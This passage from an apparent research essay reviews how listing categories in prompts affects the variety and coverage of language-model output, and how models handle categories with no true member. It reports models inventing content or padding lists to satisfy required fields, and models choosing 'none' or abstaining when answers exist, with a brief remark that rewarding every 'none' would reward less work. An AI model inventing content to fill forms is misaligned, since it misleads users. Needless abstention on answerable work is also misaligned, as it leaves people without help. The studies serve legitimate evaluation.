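The gains look smaller on a stricter test. For the *NoveltyBench* prompts, Zhang, Xin and Zhong also counted how many of the 20 answers were meaningfully different. On Qwen3-4B, the count rose from 11.0 to 13.9, while the variety rating doubled. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the count rose only from 17.9 to 18.0, and raising the temperature to 1.5 did better, at 19.3. DeepSeek had little room to improve, since the maximum was 20. But part of the difference between the count and the variety rating may come from the outlines. A change of tone or format makes two texts look different to a judge even if they give the user the same answer, so a list of tones is a poor choice for someone who needs different solutions.

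Neither study found much extra variety within a category. Zhang, Xin and Zhong produced sets of 20 texts from two, five or ten outlines. As the number of outlines rose, texts from different outlines grew further apart, but texts from the same outline stayed about as similar as before. In a related result, Ibrahim and colleagues found that showing the model earlier responses kept each response further from its nearest neighbour in the pool than the directions did. A developer who wants a thousand ordinary dates as well as a few leap days may need both methods, because directions help a model reach different regions and seeing earlier responses helps it avoid close copies.

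### When general encouragement did better

Not every list-like prompt has helped. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared 25 prompts on 81 design problems, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. They also varied each problem by adding adjectives, some deliberately odd. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

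Some of the prompts adapted methods that people use to escape familiar ideas. SCAMPER is a checklist of seven ways to change something: substitute, combine, adapt, modify, put to another use, eliminate and reverse. TRIZ, which began in Soviet engineering, provides a list of principles for resolving technical conflicts. Both are in effect category lists. Much simpler prompts told the model to go beyond obvious answers or conventional categories of ideas.

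Carichon and colleagues concluded that the simpler prompts tended to produce more novel ideas. They defined an idea's novelty as its distance in meaning from the nearest idea produced by two plain prompts. Their full results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests:

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Variety within the list | Average novelty | Novelty of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, version 1 | 24.2 | 0.433 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
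| Plain, version 2 | 19.2 | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| Best TRIZ prompt | 9.3 | 0.465 | 0.542 | 0.597 |
| Best prompt designed for AI | 23.6 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.633 |

The best prompt designed for AI had the most novel top five ideas, and SCAMPER's top five were less novel than those from either plain prompt. But SCAMPER's lists were about half as long, and the five best of 24 ideas will usually be more novel than the five best of 12, even if the average idea is no better. SCAMPER's ideas were slightly more novel on average than those from the plain prompts, and one TRIZ prompt had the highest average novelty of all 25.

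List length distorts the variety column in the other direction, favouring shorter lists. The variety score is the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour in the same list, and a shorter list has fewer other ideas that each one could be close to. SCAMPER's small lead over the plain prompts could therefore come from its shorter lists. A fair comparison would fix the number of ideas, as both a bare count and a coverage requirement normally do.

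The result is still a reason not to use whatever list happens to be available. SCAMPER lists ways to alter an idea, and two different alterations can lead to similar products. The instructions shared by all 25 prompts also told the model to list all the solutions it found, without requiring at least one under each heading. *IDEAFix* is good evidence that a borrowed creativity checklist may not help a model find its most unusual idea, but much weaker evidence about whether listing the needed kinds of item would produce one of each.

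Experiments on people had given better results for dividing a problem up. In the 1990s, Alan Dennis and colleagues studied groups that brainstormed by typing ideas into networked computers. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* (1996), groups given a problem in three parts, one after another, produced 60% more ideas than groups given the whole problem at once. This held for both MBA students and senior executives. *Research Report: The Effectiveness of Multiple Dialogues in Electronic Brainstorming* (1997) found that groups holding several discussions at once also had more good ideas and more novel ones than groups holding a single discussion. In *Structuring task and time in electronic brainstorming* (1999), Dennis, Aronson and colleagues found that dividing the task into three parts led to 40% more ideas, but splitting half an hour into three periods made no difference. They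 attributed the increase to groups spreading their attention more evenly over the possible solutions. These findings apply only partly to a model, because the groups mainly gained in the number of ideas, and a model asked for five items will usually supply five even if they cover a narrow range.

### The missing comparison

The experiments with models mostly compare separate calls that name different categories with separate calls that all make the same plain request. A chatbot user is more likely to choose between a single prompt that asks for a number of items and a single prompt that lists categories. A search of papers posted since 2025 found no experiment that compared a person's own category list with a bare count in otherwise identical prompts.

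The difference matters because separate plain calls are an easy baseline to beat. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, Claude's creative writing varied far more when it wrote all five pieces in one reply than in separate calls, and a category list would have to improve on that. Some of their prompts came close to the missing comparison, but they named only the elements to vary, such as genre, and left the model to choose the genres.

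Zhang, Xin and Zhong also tested verbalized sampling, which gets several answers from one call and so is closer to simply asking for a number of items. On short stories with GPT-5-mini, it scored 4.7 for variety, compared with 5.0 for separate plain calls and 8.7 for outlines. This suggests that categories don't do better only because separate calls do badly. However, verbalized sampling also requires a probability for each answer, and the model, rather than a person, wrote the outlines.

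The result could depend on who writes the list. A model may list only categories it can easily fill, which would make the method look more reliable than it is with someone else's list. A person may include a category that has no items, but may also name a case that the model would never have proposed. In the AttrPrompt experiment, people chose among the model's suggestions, but each combination of attributes still went into its own call.

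Another gap is in how coverage is measured. Average distance in meaning shows whether a pool is spread out, but not whether it lacks a specific case, such as a leap day. The Great Lakes test is closer to what a tester needs because the full set of answers is known, so a missing lake is easy to see.

A programmer could run a simple trial with the date function by sending "give me five different inputs" and the same request with the five fillable categories listed, ten times each in new conversations, and counting how many categories have a correct example in each reply. That count alone would favour the list, because it includes only inputs from the listed categories. The programmer should therefore also record useful inputs that fit none of the categories, such as a null value, since the model can supply them in reply to the plain request but may leave them out when given the list.

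## Building the category list and finding what it leaves out

The programmer's date list has no category for a null value. The categories a list leaves out depend a lot on where its author got the ones it includes.

An expert can name cases that have never come up. For example, someone who has worked with calendars knows that 1900 was not a leap year but 2000 was, and will want a test for this even if no user has ever entered a date from 1900. But experts' time is expensive, and they forget cases too.

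Existing data have different gaps. A log of what users typed may contain blank fields and stray spaces that an expert would find too dull to mention, but a log that runs from March to December 2025 is unlikely to contain a 29 February. If somebody has already deleted the lines that the function couldn't read, the log will also lack malformed text.

A model can write a list on almost any subject in seconds, but the usual risk is that it will include only the categories people mention most often.

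### Growing a list step by step

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe Simula, a system for generating AI training data that builds its category lists before it generates anything else. It starts from a short description, such as "a dataset of stories about cats", and works like this:

1. The model proposes factors, which are the respects in which the items can vary. For cat stories these might be the type of cat, the story format and the intended audience. A person or the model accepts or rejects each one.
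2. The model grows each factor into a tree, one level at a time. For each category, the system shows the model the broader categories above it and its neighbours on the same level, asks several times for narrower categories, and pools the answers.
3. In a separate call, the model criticises the pool. It can add missing categories, remove bad ones, merge duplicates and rewrite vague ones.
4. When a level is complete, the model can write a plan for the next one, so that it divides different parts of the tree equally finely.

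The system then repeats the last three steps down to whatever depth the user has chosen.

Asking several times helps for the same reason that repeated calls helped with test inputs. If one request has a 30% chance of listing some category, five independent requests have a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of listing it at least once. Repetition does not help with a category that the model never proposes. The critic might add it, but the critic is the same model and may miss it too.

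For the date function, the factors might be the form of the text and the date's place in the calendar and in the supported range. Adding the input's type as a factor leads almost automatically to the null value and the number 20250303, which are otherwise unlikely to appear because the later steps only divide up existing factors. A programmer with five minutes to check a model's list should probably spend them on the factors.

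Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six taxonomies published by experts. A judge model marked each category as sound or unsound and looked for its equivalent in the other tree. *Completeness* is the share of the experts' sound categories that also appear in Simula's tree. The last column below gives the share of Simula's categories that the judge found sound.

| Expert taxonomy | Completeness, single request | Completeness, Simula | Sound categories, Simula |
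|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Minerals | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Animal phyla and classes | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Risks of language models | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Harmful online content | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

On the three scientific taxonomies, Simula's longer procedure found an average of 74% of the experts' categories, and a single request found 52%. On the other three, where experts have more freedom in how they divide the subject, the averages were 78% and 50%.

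The result for chemical elements is the most informative because Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in these tests, was almost certainly trained on the periodic table, yet a single request left out more than a fifth of the elements. The longer procedure recovered nearly all of the missing ones. It also covered more minerals, but the judge rejected about two-thirds of the categories in Simula's tree. A request for one item from each category in that tree would often ask for something that doesn't exist or repeat an earlier category.

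According to the judge, the experts' lists also had gaps. On the three less settled subjects, Simula's trees contained sound categories that the experts had missed, nearly as many as the experts had listed in total. I would not draw a strong conclusion from that figure in either direction.

The judge came from the same model family as the generator, so it may have accepted categories that an expert would reject. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so current models may leave smaller gaps with either method.

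### What a missing branch costs

When a tree lacks a category, it also lacks everything that would have been under it. In Davidson and colleagues' example of types of cat, omitting "British shorthair" loses one breed, while omitting "big wild cats" loses lions, tigers and leopards. Later steps can't restore these animals, because those steps only divide categories already in the tree.

Small losses also add up from level to level. Suppose that at every level the model finds a share c of the narrower categories it should find, and that the misses are spread evenly. After d levels, the tree contains this share of the finest categories:

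share reached = cᵈ

If the list includes 90% of the categories at each level (c = 0.9), it retains 73% of the finest categories after three levels and 66% after four. Real omissions aren't spread evenly, and one near the top removes far more of the finest categories than one at the bottom.

The finished output gives little sign that the list left out a category. A thousand stories about eighty breeds of domestic cat look varied, so readers are unlikely to notice that none are about lions.

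### Categories from what people wrote

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took their categories from existing data. They wanted models to write YouTube comments as varied as people's, so they collected human comments on about 7,500 news, pop-culture and technology videos from 2018 and 2019. For each video, a program grouped the longer comments by topic and the short ones by features such as emotion and sarcasm. GPT-5 then summarised each group in a few sentences. They call these groups *aspects*, and a typical video had eight or nine.

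This method can find aspects that appear in few comments. For the trailer of *Blinded by the Light*, a film built around Bruce Springsteen's songs, excited fan reactions made up 65% of the comments, while comments about South Asian and working-class identity made up only 2%. A model asked simply for comments on the trailer might well have left out the second aspect.

To measure coverage, Tripto's team sorted the human comments on each video into clusters by meaning. A cluster counted as covered if at least one generated comment fell into it, and larger clusters counted for more. Coverage with a single model was 0.73 without aspects and 0.92 with them. Using several models without aspects raised it to only 0.78.

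However, the aspects came from the same human comments used to calculate the score, so the prompts contained something close to a summary of the answers. One comment is also enough to cover a whole cluster. The aspects raised the single model's score only from 0.56 to 0.60 on a stricter measure, the average similarity between each human comment and the closest generated one.

A separate test avoided the overlap between prompt and answers. It used about 100 videos of each type from November 2025 to early January 2026, too recent for the models to have seen in training. GPT-5.2 wrote the aspects from each video's title, channel, date and summary, without seeing any comments, although it did get statistics on how long they were. Coverage came out as follows:

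| New videos | Several models, no aspects | One model, model-written aspects | Several models, model-written aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Pop culture | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Technology | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model's own aspects helped with news, helped less with pop culture and made almost no difference for technology, where coverage was already high. Comparing these figures with the earlier 0.92 can't show that a model's list is nearly as good as one drawn from data, because the videos differ and Tripto and colleagues did not test a single model without aspects on the new ones.

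The weighting matters even more for someone who needs rare cases. If a generated set misses an aspect that accounts for 2% of the comments, its score falls by only 0.02. Leap days make up less than 0.1% of all dates, so a set of test inputs scored this way could omit them and still get more than 0.999.

They kept up to 400 top-ranked comments per video and removed spam, very toxic comments and anything not in English. That was sensible for their purpose, but a category list built from the remaining comments can't include what they filtered out.

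### How finely to divide, and what to do about overlap

A category is narrow enough when any of its members would serve the user equally well. "Impossible day" is too broad because a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year will correctly reject 2025-04-31 but wrongly accept 1900-02-29, so the two dates need separate categories. Separate categories for April 31 and June 31 would probably add nothing.

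Each further level multiplies the number of items to generate and check. With ten categories under every category, four levels produce 10,000 at the bottom. The extra detail doesn't always improve results. When Davidson and colleagues trained a small model on generated texts, drawing on the deeper levels of the trees did not by itself improve on using the top level for law-exam questions, and did slightly worse for school mathematics. It helped on all their datasets once they also varied the instructions within each category.

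*TREESYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to get a complete list without overlaps by using one tree for the whole task. At each point in the tree, a model writes ten varied sample items. A model then picks the one criterion that best separates them and sorts them into categories that exclude one another. A further step adds categories that the samples lacked. For mathematics problems, the criterion might be the type of number, and if the samples contained integers and fractions, this step might add decimals and percentages. TreeSynth repeats the process to a depth of three or four, with at most ten categories at each split, and generates items from the categories at the bottom.

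That added step is useful, but it only fills in values of the criterion already chosen. If all ten sample inputs for the date function are text, they give the model no basis for picking "type of input" as a criterion, so the null value never gets a category. Whether the categories are complete and don't overlap also depends on the model following its instructions. In the example above, a problem about 20% of 50 apples fits two categories because it contains both a percentage and an integer.

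Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitSynth* that a tree that allows each item only one place is bad at handling the many real things that belong to several groups at once. Their system instead uses a probabilistic circuit, which records which combinations of attributes are possible and how likely each should be. On WebNLG, a collection of facts about subjects such as airports and astronauts, it covered 52.1% of rare combinations, compared with 35.2% for TreeSynth.

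The objection is sound, but the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from dropping the tree. CircuitSynth also adjusts its probabilities to make rare attributes appear more often. A version that learned from a larger model's examples but lacked the built-in logical rules covered 38.2%, not much more than TreeSynth.

For a short list, a programmer can deal with overlap by hand. The text 2025-4-31 is malformed, because the month has one digit, and it also names an impossible day. If the function rejects it, the programmer can't tell which check worked, so the test for each category should have only one thing wrong with it. When items vary in several ways at once, a separate list for each factor, as in Simula, is easier to manage than one tree. A story can then have one entry from the list of cats and another from the list of audiences.

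### Why reading through the list isn't enough

People are bad at spotting gaps in a finished list by reading it, though this is the obvious check. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Its branches were the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and all other problems. The students estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

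Other students saw a diagram with three branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the share given to that branch should have grown by the full share of the missing three. The researchers repeated the experiment with experienced garage mechanics.

| Group | Missing branches | "All other" in the full diagram | "All other" if nothing went unnoticed | "All other" as estimated |
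|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The students moved between a sixth and just over a quarter of the missing share to "all other problems". The mechanics moved about two-fifths of it, so expertise helped, but they still failed to notice more than half of what was missing.

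Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, suggested that people may instead remember the missing causes and assign them to one of the remaining branches, for example by counting a faulty starter as an engine problem. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found a similar bias among managers in the hospitality business and attributed it largely to the original explanation, that people have trouble thinking of causes that aren't listed.

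The students' estimates fit that explanation better, though they don't settle the question. In the first of the reduced diagrams, the estimates for the battery, fuel and engine branches all rose by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.7. That looks more like students dividing the total among the branches they could see than moving particular faults to other branches. Both explanations are a problem for the author of a category list, because a reviewer either doesn't think of the missing case or assumes that an existing category covers it.

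A list also changes the answers people give. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only 2.4% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When the question listed those four problems, 60% chose one of them, even though the interviewer said they could name a different problem. The share choosing the quality of public schools rose from 1% to 32%. An open slot in a request to a model similarly allows answers outside the list, but these results are a reason not to rely on that slot to make up for a poor list.

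Free answers also have gaps, though. When Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important events or changes of the previous 50 years, about 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, but 30% chose it from a list. The question may have made people think of wars and assassinations instead.

### A test for omissions

A list influences whoever reads it, so the safest way to look for gaps is to collect items from people who haven't seen it or sources that weren't based on it. The programmer could ask colleagues for inputs that might break the function, search old bug reports and take a random sample from the unfiltered log. Someone then sorts these items into the listed categories and counts those that don't fit any of them. It is better if the list's author doesn't do the sorting, because they have a motive to make every item fit.

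Suppose 6 of 40 items don't fit any listed category. The best estimate is that 6/40 = 15% of such draws fall outside the list. With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 30%.

If all 40 fit, the list may still have gaps. Let u be the share of draws that fall outside it. The chance that 40 independent draws all miss the gap is (1 − u)⁴⁰, by the same reasoning that gave the chance of missing a category in separate calls. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that remains reasonably plausible:

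u = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

If all 40 items fit the listed categories, the 95% upper bound on the share of items that the list misses is about 7%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 items, all of which fit. Both calculations assume independent draws, but 40 inputs from one colleague or one chatbot reply aren't independent, because each item influences the next.

The percentage counts draws, so it doesn't show how many kinds of item are missing or how much harm they could do. The six misfits might all be null values, which one new category would cover, or they might be three nulls, two numbers and one date with a space in front of it, which would take three. Once the programmer adds the missing categories, the revised list needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because the original 40 items shaped it and will all fit. In the second case, one kind turned up only once in the 40 draws,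 so the Good–Turing estimate suggests that about 1/40, or 2.5%, of further draws will be of kinds that are still missing.

Catch-all categories can defeat the test. The date list defines an ordinary date as a valid date that belongs in no other row, so every valid date fits somewhere. For example, 1900-03-01 counts as ordinary, even though some functions wrongly put a leap day before it. The programmer should count the items in a catch-all separately and read them, because some may belong to a missing category.

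A sample of items can't reveal a missing category if the source of the sample leaves out that category too. If the same model writes the list and supplies the 40 items, it will tend to leave out the same things both times, and the list will look more complete than it is. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because different models tend to give many of the same items, as Parikh's oaks showed.

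People on the same team can also overlook the same categories. A team that works only in English may never think of a date written in Arabic-Indic digits, which Python's usual pattern for a digit also matches. Forty inputs from that team would all fit the list, and the upper bound of 7% would be correct for inputs the team might think of, but not necessarily for what users in Cairo might type. Bug reports from other countries, or from other programs that read dates, are more likely to expose such a gap than another 40 suggestions from the same team.

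## Categories that have no true member

Searching for missing categories makes a list longer, and some of the added categories may be empty. For example, a colleague who remembers a bug with flight times might suggest "time zone", and the programmer might add it without checking whether it could apply to a function that takes only a date.

A user who asks for one item from each of six categories explicitly requests six items. Permission to leave a line blank is only implied, because common sense says that nobody wants an item that doesn't exist. The label also suggests that the programmer believes such an input exists. A human assistant might ask about it, but a model often has to produce the whole reply at once.

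### A range that includes zero

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, tested GPT-5 on a task with no correct items. They gave it a letter of political advice from AD 659, addressed to a new governor of Egypt, and asked for evidence that the letter advocated bicameralism, the division of a legislature into two chambers. It contains no such evidence. Some prompts asked for 1–10 pieces of evidence and others for 0–10. Half of each kind also told the model that it could say "There is no evidence for that!" Each of the four versions ran 50 times, with these average numbers of items:

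| Number requested | Without the added sentence | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| 0–10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |

Lowering the minimum to zero reduced the count by only about two items. A reply with no items would have satisfied the 0–10 instruction, but GPT-5 still gave more than five on average. The added sentence had a much larger effect, even where it contradicted the range. When the prompt asked for 1–10 items, 49 of the 50 runs returned none and the other returned eight.

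A range that includes zero makes an empty reply acceptable, but the rest of the prompt is still a request for evidence in a specified format. The added sentence gives the model something else to write. It may also hint that the evidence is missing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no letter that advocated two chambers, so a model that always reported finding no evidence would have got a perfect score.

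Sanaei and Rajabzadeh found the same tendency in all four leading models they tested. Some models identified the task as impossible or anachronistic in their visible reasoning but supplied the items anyway. Better knowledge of the subject would not have prevented those forced fits.

### Forms with required fields

When a program will read the reply, the request often gives the model a form to fill in, usually in JSON, which stores values under named fields. A *schema* defines which fields must appear and what they may contain. Requiring a field for each category is the strictest form of coverage requirement.

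Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, kept the question the same and changed only the format of the answer. The inputs included social-media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

- a few sentences of free text
- a form in which the model could enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty
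- a form with required fields and no such escape value

The table shows how often the models invented a reaction. Most figures come from 40 trials.

| Model | Free text | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
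| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 82–100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always stated in free text that it had no replies to work from. When given a form, it always stated this if the form had an escape value, and always invented a reaction if it didn't. The escape value made little difference for most of the other models. Many of them also invented reactions in free text, so the form can't be the only cause of the invention.

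Usman attributes the pattern to training that makes following a schema a hard rule and admitting ignorance only a preference. Consistent with this, a further test found that an instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention in free text from 39% to 4%, but made no difference to four of the six models tested when fields were required. Writing "say so if a category is empty" above a form that accepts only dates may therefore not help.

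The type of field also matters. Usman repeated the test with customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 trials, because that field accepted only values from a fixed list. In the field for a representative quotation, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quotation was available and never invented one. A model replying in ordinary text can likewise write "none" beside a label, even if nobody has told it that "none" is an option.

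In the control, the ticket included a transcript, and GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. The Claude models therefore refused on the other tickets because evidence was missing, not because they were generally reluctant to fill in forms. The control used the form without an escape value, so it doesn't show whether the models would have overused one if offered.

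Refusing also causes problems, because a program that expects JSON will treat a prose refusal as a failure and may discard the other fields along with the problematic one. Haiku's 0% in the last column comes from 40 replies in which it explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. GPT-5.5 with the escape value was the only combination in the table that avoided both invented answers and broken forms.

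### Real text in the wrong place

When a model must give an item and no true one exists, it may use real text that doesn't fit instead of making something up. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to list items such as requests, medications or people from real documents. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. A model listed the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

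Their set included 105 documents with no true item. The table shows how often the models listed something anyway.

| Minimum number of entries | Replies with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 35% |
| One, stated in the schema | 42% |
| One, enforced by the software | 82% |
| One, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 30% |

When software enforced a minimum number of items by blocking any output that broke the rule, allowing "N/A" removed more than half of the false entries. It helped less when the minimum was three or five and the document contained fewer items, lowering the share of padded lists from 90% to 51%.

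The date list could also have the second problem. The category "edge of the supported range" has only two members, the earliest and latest dates. A programmer who asks for three inputs from every category will get at least one forced fit there, even though the category isn't empty.

Forced fits are hard to detect automatically when they reuse real text. When the schema stated a minimum of three or five entries but the software didn't enforce it, about 63% of the surplus entries were real passages of the wrong kind, and almost half of all surplus entries passed a check for whether their text appeared in the document. The time-zone entry 2025-03-03+09:00 is similar, since most of it is a valid date.

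### A long list with permission to skip

A long list of categories can do harm even when the prompt explicitly allows the model to skip some. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 24 models describe 657 images. A text-only model then answered multiple-choice questions about each image using only the description. In one prompt, the researchers asked for a very long and detailed caption. In another, they listed the kinds of information the questions would cover and told the captioning model to skip any that didn't apply.

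The second prompt revealed the exam topics, but it led to worse results in 23 of 25 broad categories, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Yang and colleagues' description of the prompts indicates that each one listed only the 15 to 22 subcategories for its own type of image, although they say in one place that the prompt listed all 69, which is the total for four types.

Many of those subcategories would have been empty for a given image. For example, the list for documents covers charts, tables and diagrams, none of which appear on a page of plain text. Yang and colleagues suggest that the list may have pressured models to fabricate details, but missing content would explain their figures at least as well. A confidently invented detail should usually produce a wrong answer, yet the text-only model's share of "can't answer" responses rose by 8.8 points, which leaves only about 2 points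 for additional wrong answers. They propose that the text-only model identified the invented details as unreliable, but it had no images to check them against.

Their second explanation is that models imitated the format of the list and wrote a thin sentence for each heading. The captions written from the list were the longest, averaging 650 words compared with 510 for the detailed captions, yet they conveyed less. The prompts also differed in that only one asked for detail and the other was much longer, which may itself have distracted the models. A fair test would add the same request for detail to both prompts and include a third, equally long prompt without categories.

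The size of the drop depended heavily on the model. On documents, GPT-5 fell from 90% to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 85% to 83%. Deleting categories that obviously don't apply before sending a list is still worthwhile, because a model that is allowed to skip them has to work out which ones to skip.

### From documents to ideas

All these experiments asked models to report what a text or an image contained. A category was empty if nothing in the source fit it, and anything the model added was an error. When someone asks for slogans or stories, they want the model to invent them, and it is always possible to write one that fits a category like "a funny slogan".

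Categories for new items become empty for a different reason, because they conflict with something else in the request. There is no true slogan about the low price of a product that has no price yet, and no time-zone input for a function that ignores time zones. The pressure to fill the slot is the same as in a form, so forced fits should occur here too. How often they occur is unknown. The rates from *PhantomFill* or *Padding to k* don't simply carry over, because a model generating ideas has no document to copy from but has more freedom to reinterpret the category until something fits.

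Errors of this kind are also harder to prove. Anyone can search a letter for two legislative chambers, but it can be a matter of taste whether a strange combination of story elements is impossible or merely original.

### Crossing two lists

Combining lists can create empty categories even when every entry on each list is valid. Suppose the programmer has one list for the form of the input (YYYY-MM-DD, slashes, a blank field, a null value) and another for the date's place in the calendar (ordinary, leap day, impossible day, edge of the range). Combining them gives 4 × 4 = 16 categories. A blank field or a null value contains no date, so it can't match any entry on the second list, and 8 of the 16 categories are empty.

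A third list, for the seven days of the week, raises the total to 112 combinations. The eight blank and null combinations become 56 empty ones. An impossible day has no weekday, which adds 14 more. Python's earliest date is a Monday and its latest is a Friday, so the other five weekdays have no edge date, which adds another 10 across the two written forms. This leaves 80 of the 112 combinations empty, or 71%, up from 50%.

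The programmer can avoid most of this problem by ruling out impossible combinations before asking the AI for items, as software testers did with constraints. That is practical with 112 combinations but not with millions.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, combined lists of themes, domains and methods taken from research papers. They named their system after Llull, a thirteenth-century thinker who sought knowledge by rotating discs of concepts into new combinations, and each list serves as one disc. For one conference, ACL 2024, a model extracted 307 themes, 300 domains and 54 methods, which give almost five million combinations. Another model then wrote a research paper title for each selected combination.

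They compared 100 titles made from randomly chosen elements with 100 made from the most common ones:

| Elements | Diversity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Most common | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Relevance measures how closely the wording matches the titles of papers at the following year's conference. Random crossing roughly doubled diversity and halved relevance.

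The diversity figure makes the random method look better than it is, because that method used each element at most once while the other kept reusing popular elements. Low relevance doesn't prove that a combination is empty, since an original idea might share few words with next year's papers. Zhao and colleagues say that the scores don't rank ideas by quality, and they propose learning which elements go together coherently.

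Their prompt for writing the titles called for one title good enough for a top conference and no other text, which left no way to reject a combination. Any three elements would therefore produce a polished title, whether or not a research project could be built on them. In an earlier experiment on training texts, random crossing produced the news article about a federal budget in Tokyo in much the same way.

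### The time-zone category, with and without a none option

Without a "none" option, the model could fill the time-zone line with something other than an offset. It could add a time, as in 2025-03-03T23:30, which is also malformed text, or repeat the ordinary date with a comment that the user is in Tokyo.

With a none option, the line could read "None: the function receives a date with no time or place." The programmer would then know to remove the category, and might also ask the more useful question of where the date comes from. If another part of the program works out today's date, time zones matter a great deal there, and that part needs its own tests.

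If the model is allowed to answer "none", it may no longer supply a date with an offset, which is a useful test of malformed text. The programmer can instead ask for such a date in the malformed text category.

Offering the option doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports tests of models on lists of choices in which "none of the above" was the only correct answer. When the wrong choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none" for 93% to 100% of the lists. When the wrong choices were the ones originally written for the example, the rate was 79% to 88% for HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

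A "none" option is least reliable when something close to a true member is available, such as a date with an offset. In one test in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the correct answer was missing and the instructions allowed models to choose "none". The rate of false answers ranged from 12% to 97.5% across the eleven models. A programmer can test a particular model by adding a category that is certainly empty, such as "a date on the 32nd of a month that the function should accept".

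### When the model says "none" too easily

"None" is also the easiest entry to write. If a request allows it, a model could write "none" for all six entries, and a scoring rule that accepted every "none" would give that reply full marks. Training on such a rule would reward the model for doing less work. The experiments below show models using "none" when an answer exists, but they don't show that models do so to save effort.

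Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answers were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option made little difference.

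The models could solve some of the problems they had skipped. Without the extra option, they got about 66% of those problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they solved only about a third of the skipped problems, because 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. Skipping the other two-thirds may have been sensible.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was present, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, so abstaining depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer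 was available.

That option let the model say that it didn't know, which is different from saying that no correct answer exists. The Arctic questions required specialist knowledge, so the model may have abstained on some of them because it didn't know the answer. In a category list, "none" should mean that the category has no true member, and a model that is unsure should have to say so separately.

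Including an example of a "none" answer in the prompt can also encourage more of them. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that when the prompt included an unanswerable example, 13 models together produced 272 new refusals to answer answerable questions. The models' earlier answers to those questions had been about as good as the answers they continued to give, so the example did not selectively remove bad answers.

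Whether the none option reduces the total number of errors depends on how many categories are empty. Let e be the share of empty categories, f the rate of forced fits in them without the option, and f′ the rate with it. Let b be the rate at which the option makes the model wrongly report "none" for a category that has members. The option reduces errors if

e(f − f′) > (1 − e)b

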